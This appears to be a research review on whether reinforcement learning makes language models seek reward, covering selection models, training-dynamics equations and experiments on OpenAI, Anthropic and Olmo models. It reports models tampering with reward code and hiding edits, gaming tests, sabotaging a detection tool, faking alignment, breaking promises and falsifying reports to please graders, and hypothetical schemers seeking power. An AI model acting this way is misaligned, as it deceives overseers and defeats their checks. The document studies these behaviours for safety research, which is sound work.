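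Experiments in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) support the first part of Gwern's argument. Legg was a co-author, and Mikulik had earlier written *Utility ≠ Reward*. The team trained networks with memory on many related prediction tasks and slot-machine problems, a procedure called meta-learning. They then compared the networks with Bayes-optimal agents, which weigh the evidence correctly and earn the highest possible expected reward, averaged over the tasks.

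The trained networks behaved like the Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar internal structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of this kind of training, so further training doesn't tend to change a network once it becomes one. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight, so these experiments are the best evidence that ordinary training can produce something like a small AIXI, at least for a narrow set of tasks.

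The training tasks limit what we can infer about an agent's goals, because Bayes-optimality on those tasks determines how the agent should act only in situations that can arise in them. If none of the tasks lets the agent interfere with its reward, two networks could both be optimal in training and still act differently once they are able to interfere.

Meta-learning also does not always produce AIXI's attitude to reward. AIXI maximizes the expected total, so it would give up a certain reward of 1 for an even chance of 2.1 or nothing. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that standard meta-training produces agents that are also risk-neutral. It describes changes to the training procedure that produced risk-sensitive agents, and others that behaved differently when they detected that they lacked knowledge of a situation.

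#### Learning Solomonoff's method

Other researchers have tried to train networks to do the predictive half of AIXI. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on the output of programs run on universal Turing machines, which exposed the networks to a very broad range of patterns. The results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data, bringing them closer to Solomonoff's ideal.

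Trained systems cannot reach AIXI. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that works out from experience which universal prior to use, but finds it as uncomputable as Solomonoff's original method. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether the method is a suitable ideal for machine learning. It cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that a universal predictor should be computable and should learn every computable sequence, but no predictor can do both. For any computable predictor of the next bit, someone can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite bit. The program's output is a computable sequence, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. A trained network is a computable predictor, so it can be general only to a degree.

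Improving a network's predictions does not give it an objective. A network trained on the output of random programs would forecast rewards as readily as temperatures, with no preference for high numbers in either.

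## When training favours attention to reward

A network can predict rewards well without pursuing them, and AIXI's equation does not explain why training would make it pursue them. A newer defence of the reward-maximizer picture therefore does not rely on AIXI. It starts with a model that sometimes thinks about how a grader will score its work, and examines when training would make such thoughts more common. Turner accepted in 2025 that language models can have these thoughts from their first attempts, so the remaining question is whether reward makes them more common.

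### Patterns that cause their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, state the defence in general terms. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. One of Turner's examples is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to reach out when it sees trash in front of it. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens such patterns according to the behaviour they produce. Mallen and Shlegeris predict that a pattern will gain influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected, weighted by how likely the pattern was to begin with. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that this vocabulary could speed up alignment research, partly because it may better match what happens in training.

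In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions based on a prediction that they will lead to some result X. X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. Calling a network an "X-seeker" is a way to predict its behaviour, even if no separate part of the network represents a wish for X.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram to find out how strongly training selects for a motivation. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. That reward determines which patterns still have influence when developers release the agent. An agent motivated to pass only the correct tests does well, but if some tests contain mistakes, an agent that passes those too earns more.

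Training favours some motivations only while the agent's options are limited. Suppose the developers save a copy of every reward in a log file, and the agent wants the numbers in the log to be high. If its best option is to pass the tests, doing so raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, so training strengthens the motivation. If it learns to edit the log, it changes only the copy, so the editing doesn't strengthen the motivation. The forecasts about AIXI didn't need to distinguish the logged reward from the reward used in training, because AIXI's equation includes only the reward it perceives.

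### Reward-seeking and its rivals

An agent that maximizes its reward is as fit as possible in this simple diagram, but so are agents with several other motives. Mallen and Shlegeris define a fitness-seeker as a system whose final aim is its own influence on the released AI, or a close cause of that influence. Reward is one such cause, so reward-seekers are fitness-seekers. Influence-seekers, which choose the actions that most help them to be selected, are fitness-seekers too.

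Developers could distinguish a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to remove its reward-seeking. An influence-seeker declines, because it would lose its influence by accepting. The test resembles Turner's choice between reward and the task, and an influence-seeker would pass it even if it didn't care about the task.

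| Motive | What the system pursues | Expected behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High reward | Probably keeps doing whatever would score well |
| Influence-seeking | Its own continued influence | Avoids anything that would lead developers to retrain or withdraw it |
| Scheming | Something that influence makes possible, such as more paperclips in the long run | Tries to gain long-term power |
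| A mixture of narrow motives | Many separate aims and habits that together earn high reward | Depends on the mixture, and may look much like its behaviour in training |

Schemers are slightly less fit than they may appear from the table, because a schemer might risk its influence by copying its weights to another computer or deliberately doing poor safety research. It might also mistake a trap set by developers for a real opportunity. Mallen and Shlegeris still note that many people find schemers the most frightening possibility, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. They consider fitness-seekers more controllable in one sense, because fitness-seekers are somewhat likely to keep following local incentives after release, but they don't consider them safe.

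A mixture of narrow motives is closest to Turner's account of learning. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each may be enough to earn nearly all the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model built by Anthropic researchers that games its graders in coding tasks but behaves well in chat. They expect such mixtures to do badly when training keeps adding new kinds of task. In an unfamiliar task, the model has no suitable habit yet, but it may already know what the grader will reward, so each new task slightly strengthens the general motive to seek reward. They compare this to pretraining, where a language model learns general patterns because these help with far more text than a memorized passage does.

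#### Starting points and release decisions

Training may not produce the motive that would earn the most reward, because it starts from a particular point and stops before it has found the best behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of specification gaming that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates.

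Other factors favour different motives. Far more long-term goals lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking, which favours scheming if training picks at random among motives that score equally well. Fitness-seeking requires less reasoning than scheming because the system doesn't have to work out how reward serves a distant goal, and narrow habits require even less. The motives developers intend may also start with an advantage, because the system trains on text that describes them and learns to imitate people who have them. A schemer that spends all of training earning reward never uses its other plans, so those may weaken and leave a reward-seeker.

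Developers also test a model before release, and may change its training if they dislike the results. Selection therefore no longer most favours a strict reward-seeker that fails these tests. When training rewards behaviour that later tests penalize, this makes a misaligned motive less likely to persist, but it also favours motives that lead a system to behave well only when it expects a test.

### How fast a pattern spreads

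Knowing which behaviour earns the most reward is not enough to predict whether training will produce it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, compares incentives. If breaking a safety rule adds 1 to an agent's reward and a monitor catches it one time in ten, with a penalty of 5, each violation adds 0.5 on average. A model of training dynamics must also include how often the agent breaks the rule at first and how much each update changes that frequency.

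The simplest such model is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts that contain some pattern, such as reasoning about the grader. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,(R_1 - R_0)\,p(1-p)$$

where $R_1$ is the average reward of attempts with the pattern, $R_0$ is the average reward of the others, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The equation is easier to use with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise by the constant amount $\eta(R_1 - R_0)$ at each step. Suppose that attempts with the pattern earn 0.7, the others earn 0.6, and $\eta$ is 1. The log-odds then rise by 0.1 a step. A pattern that starts at 1 per cent has log-odds of about −4.6, and an even share has log-odds of 0, so the pattern reaches 50 per cent in about 46 steps. After another 46 it reaches 99 per cent.

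The gap in reward can therefore be small. Halving it doubles the time needed but doesn't change the outcome, as long as the gap lasts. A low starting share also matters little, since a pattern that begins in one attempt out of 10,000 needs only twice as long as one that begins in one out of 100.

This last result depends heavily on the choice of equation. Cen and Chi's policy gradient formula gives rare actions smaller updates. With two options, the log-odds rise in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which at 1 per cent is about a twenty-fifth of its value at 50 per cent. The table compares the two equations when both raise the log-odds by 0.1 per step at $p$ = 50 per cent.

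| Starting share | Steps to 50 per cent, replicator equation | Steps to 50 per cent, policy gradient with a separate score for each option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 22 | 33 |
| 1 per cent | 46 | 270 |
| 0.01 per cent | 92 | About 25,000 |

Neither equation exactly describes a large network, because such a network shares weights between situations. But anyone who uses the replicator equation to argue that a rare habit of thinking about reward will soon take over is already assuming that rarity is a minor obstacle.

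Under both equations, common patterns gain more percentage points per step than rare ones with the same advantage. The research group Geodesic calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The group's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how the properties a model acquired in earlier training change the effect of reinforcement learning.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

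*Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, extends equations of this type to reward-seeking. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, for its own sake or as a means, and acts on that reasoning in many environments. The essay sorts attempts by whether they contain such reasoning. It treats reward-seeking as always fit, assuming that the model is intelligent enough and can infer what the grader rewards, and that developers do not penalize long reasoning.

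Each kind of attempt has its own skill, meaning the average reward it earns, and both skills can improve until they reach the same ceiling. A model could therefore earn full reward without ever thinking about reward. Whether it ends up doing so depends on four quantities:

- the initial share of attempts that involve reward-seeking
- the skill gap, which is how much better those attempts score
- the learnability of each skill, or how fast it improves with practice
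- transfer, or how much training in one environment changes behaviour in the others.

Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. If reward-seeking starts at 1 per cent, the direct approach gets 99 per cent of the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Suppose the advantage of reward-seeking starts at the same level as before but halves every 20 steps. The log-odds then rise by only about 2.9 instead of rising forever, and the share of reward-seeking levels off at 15 per cent. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage that the direct approach is slow to remove. It can also win with no initial advantage if the model learns it much faster than the direct approach.

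Training in more environments can change the result, depending on which kind of learning transfers better. If updates in the other environments double the speed at which reward-seeking spreads, while the direct approach still takes 20 steps to halve the gap, the share reaches 76 per cent instead of 15. But if the direct approach also transfers, so that the gap halves in 10 steps, the share again stalls at 15 per cent.

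*Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking to have an advantage. Inferring what a grader will reward may help with a coding task, a mathematics problem and an essay, whereas a trick for one may be useless for the others. In the simplest case of many equally similar environments, the equations reduce to those for one environment with faster learning. When reward-seeking has an initial advantage, the essay finds that a model that starts with less reward-seeking needs more environments before reward-seeking takes over. This scaling law is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

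The essay then simulates environments that differ in their starting skills, speeds of learning and similarity to one another. Reward-seeking still increased with variety, provided that reward-seeking improved skill on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills did. The conclusion therefore doesn't require identical environments. But the simulations assume those two conditions, so they can't show that real training meets them.

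### Variety at fixed compute

In the toy model, adding environments also adds training, because the model trains on all of them in parallel. Developers, however, usually have a limited budget to divide. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including Shlegeris and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, addresses this case. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test qualitative arguments about which traits will spread on a common basis. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework in experiments with different models and training pipelines. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

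A small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose developers can run 1,000 updates, and each update raises the log-odds of a useful pattern by 0.1 in the environment where the update happens. Each update elsewhere raises the log-odds of a general pattern by 0.02 but does nothing for a narrow trick. Both start with a probability of 1 per cent.

With 10 environments and 100 updates in each, the trick reaches 99.6 per cent in its own environment and the general pattern gets even closer to 100. With 100 environments and 10 updates in each, the trick reaches only 2.7 per cent, but the general pattern still reaches almost 100 because it also gains from the other 990 updates. Variety favours the general pattern here only by giving each narrow trick fewer updates.

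Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks including software engineering, mathematics, science, web search and professional work. In a run that size, a pattern that occurs once in a million attempts would appear about 100 times even if training never made it more common, so it is much less likely to go unexplored than the reward button in Turner's example. The model's abilities showed no sign of a plateau as compute increased. This is a reason for caution about toy models that assume training continues until nothing changes, since their final shares may differ greatly from the shares when developers stop training.

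A pattern can be general without concerning reward. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well. Following instructions carefully works in most environments too, so variety in training should also favour it. Variety favours reward-seeking over following instructions only where graders reward something other than what was asked. The prediction is therefore most worrying when training combines many kinds of task with many imperfect graders. So far, researchers have found a rise in reward-seeking in an OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found none in the open model Olmo 3.

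### Traits that rise without a reward of their own

Breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations many also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, look for the same effect in language models. They define a trait as any property that can be scored for a prompt and its answer, and derive an equation for how its average level $T$ changes in one update:

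$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For each answer, $s$ is its trait score before the update and $\omega$ is its new probability divided by its old one. The covariance measures selection, which is whether answers with more of the trait became more probable. The other term measures whether the same answer now has a different score. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, such as flattering the user, because the same answer gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

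If 40 per cent of a model's answers mention the grader and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as probable, their share rises to 48 per cent. If an answer scores 1 for mentioning the grader and 0 otherwise, the covariance between that score and the factor by which the update multiplies the answer's probability is 1.2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the rise. The replicator equation is a special case of this relation, in which the change in an answer's probability depends only on whether it has the trait and how much the trait adds to its reward.

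Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts included hints, such as a statement that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Those trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no hints, did not. The equation's estimates ended within 0.033 of the measured change.

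Following the hint itself helped the model earn reward. With four options, a guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so a model that could not do the arithmetic would earn more by following a hint that was right half the time. Training could strengthen reward-seeking in the same way, without rewarding it as such, if attention to the grader helped the model to score. Floppy ears differ because they need not have made the foxes any tamer.

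Another experiment tracked features inside a model while it learned to solve word problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features. They followed 15 features whose initial correlation with reward was positive, negative or close to zero. Training changed only the later layers, so each feature's score for a given answer stayed fixed. Over 20 updates, features with a positive correlation generally rose and those with a negative correlation generally fell. Most of this change happened in the first five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that. Across three runs, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02.

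The Price equation follows from the definitions and would hold exactly if researchers could measure every possible answer. The experiments show that samples of answers are enough to estimate its terms accurately. But calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the update, so the equation explains a change that has already happened rather than predicting one. Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting method and say that forecasts would need further assumptions about how the model evolves. *Physics of RL* supplies such assumptions, but they still need evidence.

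### Shared skills and the cost of thinking

The toy model assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve attempts that involve reward-seeking, and vice versa. The essay calls this assumption probably unrealistic. A coding agent that reasons about what the tests check still has to write the code, and it uses the same coding skill either way. If direct skill improves reward-seeking attempts but not the reverse, reward-seeking spreads more easily than in the original model. If almost all the skill is shared, the two kinds of attempt differ only by what knowledge of the grader adds, which may be close to nothing when the grader checks exactly what the task asks for.

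One commenter thought the model should also include the overhead of reasoning about the grader. If this reasoning adds 0.02 to the average reward but the extra text incurs a length penalty of 0.03, the gap is −0.01 and the pattern becomes rarer. The commenter saw that efficiency could also favour reward-seeking, because a single skill for working out what graders reward might be easier to learn than a separate skill for every environment. But if reward-seeking depends on those separate skills anyway, the trained model gains more by improving them than by adding thoughts about reward.

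*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could settle some of these questions. Researchers would first train a language model so that reasoning about reward is fairly common and gives it a known advantage in certain environments. They would then train it further in each environment alone, and check whether the share of reward-seeking follows an S-shaped curve and grows faster where the advantage is larger. Finally, they would train it in several environments at once to see whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting share. The essay describes this approach as more promising than analysing existing training runs, where too many things change at once.

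### Foresight and the grader

Steven Byrnes objected that the essay's distinction between seeking reward and merely taking well-rewarded actions combines the question of whether the system plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grader as a part of the world it could change or acts as if the grader were fixed. His example is Silver and Sutton's health assistant, which earns reward from measurements such as the user's step count.

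| | Treats the grader as part of the world | Acts as if the grader were fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Secretly prepares to seize the reward signal and stop anyone from taking it back | Secretly prepares to force the user to exercise forever |
| Does not plan ahead | Tampers slightly by chance, receives more reward, and tampers more and more | Puts slight pressure on the user by chance, receives more reward, and becomes steadily more coercive |

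AIXI belongs in the upper left cell. A policy gradient could produce the lower-left behaviour in a system that never reasons about reward, so counting the system's thoughts about graders would not detect it. A system in the upper right leaves its reward signal alone but is just as dangerous to the user as one in the upper left.

The essay's author replied that the model was not meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones. A reward-seeker could work out what a good grader would reward and do that, and so might turn out to be the helpful assistant its designers intended. The model also doesn't specify what the system takes reward to be, which could be the grader's approval, whatever will change its weights, or the number in a particular memory location. Only a system that cares about the number in memory has AIXI's reason to overwrite it.

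Other commenters disagreed about whether deception requires reward-seeking. One argued that a system with a badly chosen long-term goal could behave well until it had an opportunity to act, without reasoning about reward. Another answered that a system must reason about its reward to stop training from changing its goals. But the same commenter noted that a system trying only to pass a safety test before release could deceive its developers by reasoning about the test, so less reasoning about reward would not rule out deception.

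## Tests of reward-seeking in language models

To tell whether a model that cheats on its tests wants reward, researchers need to know what it did and what would have changed its behaviour. People often treat the cheating alone as proof that training with reward produces systems that want reward. Suppose developers train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of unit tests. Researchers could report four different findings about this agent, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

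| Finding | What the coding agent does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Writes a program that only returns the answers the tests check | The program itself |
| Reward tampering | Edits the script that turns test results into a reward | A record of the edit |
| Reward-seeking | Behaves differently when it has different beliefs about what earns reward | A comparison of similar agents with different beliefs |
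| Being a reward optimizer | Reliably prefers reward without a working program to a working program without reward | Many choices between the two, in varied tasks |

An agent can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the rest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This model games its tests, but possibly from habit, without considering what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker with an accurate grader might never game its tests, because honest work would score best. An agent with an unrelated goal might tamper with its reward only to stop training from changing that goal.

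Gaming and tampering can overlap. An agent that rewrites the unit tests has found an unintended way to pass, and it has also changed part of the process that computes its reward.

### From flattery to tampering

In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. In the early tasks, the model could earn reward by flattering users or agreeing with their political views. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then tested for tampering by putting the model in a setting it had not trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its own reward.

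The model overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those trials it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. Turner cites a lower figure, 8 in about 33,000. A model that had not trained on the gaming tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials, so training on them made tampering more likely. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

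Turner counts this experiment as support for the 2022 essay because, even after training that encouraged it to cheat, the model left an obviously editable reward function alone more than 99 per cent of the time. The low rate is good evidence that the model was not a reward optimizer, but weaker evidence about what further training would produce. Denison and colleagues measured tampering without rewarding it. If training did reward it, a policy gradient could reinforce the behaviour even from a rate of 0.14 per cent.

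### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

"Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL" (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, used coding tasks from the company's real training that were known to be open to gaming. The researchers first told a pretrained model about some tricks, either in its prompt or by training it further on documents that described them. One trick is to end the test program early with the code that signals success, so that the grader records a pass even though the tests never finished. The model then learned to use the tricks during reinforcement learning on the coding tasks.

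As the model learned to cheat on the tests, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to them. When researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

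None of this sabotage earned the model reward during training, so a wish for reward is not the obvious explanation. In a further experiment that suggests another explanation, MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompts saying that gaming the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still gamed them almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward function and most of the rewarded behaviour were unchanged, but cheating no longer meant disobeying anyone. This fits Turner's view that training can reinforce many things that accompany a rewarded action, and it shows that the result can be dangerous even if the model never comes to value reward.

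### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Neither experiment measured whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. Apollo Research and OpenAI have run the most direct test so far. The full account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model after release.

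One way to test for reward-seeking is to read a model's written reasoning, but this can miss cases because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. In evaluations meant to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

Researchers could also state the grader's preference in the prompt. This sometimes works. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, a late o3 checkpoint returned 4. A more suspicious model may recognize such a prompt as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, did this when a grader's preference conflicted with a user's, and wrote its code in the user's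 style.

#### How the documents work

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training, before it saw any task. They described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style. Another language model expanded this description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model being tested to predict the text, as in pretraining. The documents described only what the grader rewards and never showed an AI acting on that information, because the model might otherwise have imitated the behaviour it read about.

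Most of the experiments used pairs of Python styles that are equally correct. In one pair, a program builds a list with either a list comprehension, which is a single expression, or a for-loop, which adds items one at a time. The other pairs were single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors gracefully or stops at once. Since neither style suits the task better, any shift should come from the documents.

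Teaching the model only about the grader gave ambiguous results. A model that writes more comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too and be writing them for the users' sake. A model made this kind of inference in early trials. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted them.

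Højmark and colleagues solved this by setting the grader against a rival authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. If $f$ is a feature such as using comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the rival, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of answers with the feature, $G_f$ means that the copy learned that the grader prefers it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the rival prefers the opposite. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 40 per cent. The gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. If reading so much about comprehensions simply made both copies use them more, the increase would cancel out.

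The researchers compared features using log-odds, the scale on which training moved patterns at a steady rate in the replicator equation. A style that a model already uses 95 per cent of the time can rise by at most five percentage points, however strongly the grader influences it. In log-odds, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent is about four times as large as one from 50 to 60 per cent.

#### Checks on models with known loyalties

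To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. For example, on comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader before this training, and that this version had learned its intended preference least well. That explanation is plausible, but differences between the documents could also bias every measurement towards one authority. Such a bias would affect all versions of a model equally, so changes in the gap are more trustworthy than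 its absolute size.

Another check used models that Redwood Research had trained to game coding tests. These models had learned to edit the test files, a trick that none of the documents mentioned. The training raised gpt-oss-120b's gap on comprehensions, averaged over three rival authorities, from 33 to 86 points. The same kind of training raised the gap of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to game tests more strongly than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned more openly about reward.

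These increases suggest that learning one way to cheat can lead a model to try to satisfy the grader's preferences in general, even preferences about quotation marks. They do not show that ordinary training has the same effect, because these models were trained on tasks that rewarded cheating.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

The team also tested a more realistic case, OpenAI's o3. They took four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, without any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, all three styles and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

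The average gap in favour of the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to all authorities. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on longer programming exercises, where the gap did not grow for some rivals. The researchers concluded that neither better learning of the documents nor the extra chance to recall them during longer reasoning explained the trend.

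#### Keeping a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a program. A supervisor will grant access only if the model promises never to use the tool, so the model can finish the program only by breaking its promise. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

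| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second task, in which the model can avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

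In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it stopped, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before learning any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion (87 per cent), so those documents did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after learning either set of documents, probably because both sets discuss honesty a great deal.

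A developer could make a reward-seeking model honest by convincing it that its grader rewards honesty, but its honesty would then depend on that belief. The model might behave differently once it concluded that no grader was watching. A safety test is itself a grader, so a good score would not reveal the problem.

#### How far the result extends

The evidence comes from a single training run of one kind of model, and mostly from short tasks. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. To estimate how much rates vary between copies, the team trained a smaller model five times on different samples of the same documents. Its preference for comprehensions ranged from 82 to 88 per cent. The samples overlapped heavily, so the true noise is probably larger, but it would have to be much larger to produce a gap of 78 points.

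The method also depends on the model accepting what it reads. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that a model doubted its new beliefs and found no clear cases. On the paper's LessWrong discussion page, *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader wondered whether this acceptance would last once developers used such measurements in training and models learned to distrust documents too. The researchers also worry that more capable models might notice the change in their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

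### The attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3

On 4 December 2026, vigji reported having tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 during ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, which used tasks that a program can check automatically, as coding and mathematics training usually does.

The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning did not make Olmo 3 a reward-seeker. If so, the rise in o3 depends on something about its training and is not an inevitable result of rewarding a language model. However, a failure to detect reward-seeking is harder to interpret than a detection. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training many times before the measurements became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model may just reflect a poor setup. Even in their experiments,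 models that could state the new facts when asked directly often failed to recall them while writing code.

The two models also had different training before the comparison. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often Olmo 3's output mentions that it may be undergoing a test. The rate was only about 1 per cent in pretraining. It rose when developers trained the model on example answers, fell sharply when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in a later version. Olmo 3 therefore becomes more alert to tests during reinforcement learning, but the earlier training on pairs of answers may have weakened the habits that reinforcement learning could turn into reward-seeking. Or the model may notice tests without trying to please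 whoever grades them.

The results may also depend on the model. Kimi K2.5 responded much less than gpt-oss-120b to the same documents and similar training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. It found that gpt-oss models became significantly more likely to use exploits they had not practised, whether or not anyone asked them to cheat. OpenAI's models may generalize from particular exploits to graders more readily than other models do. Documents about OpenAI's graders and leadership may also be more relevant to an OpenAI model.

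The amount and variety of training could also explain the difference, since the toy models predict that reward-seeking spreads more easily across many kinds of task. Nobody has yet separated these explanations, but some should be testable because vigji released the code, the documents and every output, and the original team also published its documents. A first step would be to check whether Olmo 3 recalled its new beliefs during the tasks. If it did, the null result would be much stronger evidence.

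### Grader awareness in released models

Developers and outside evaluators have found related behaviour in more recent systems. Anthropic describes some of it in its system cards, its reports on the abilities and risks of new models. Højmark and colleagues summarize these findings and report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

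Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to exploit from tasks that are not, and that this distinction becomes stronger during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The selection argument requires attention to the grader to be useful in real training, and this result suggests that it did help the model score in at least some of its training tasks. The result does not show that the model would follow the grader against its developers' wishes, which researchers tested in o3 with the paired documents.

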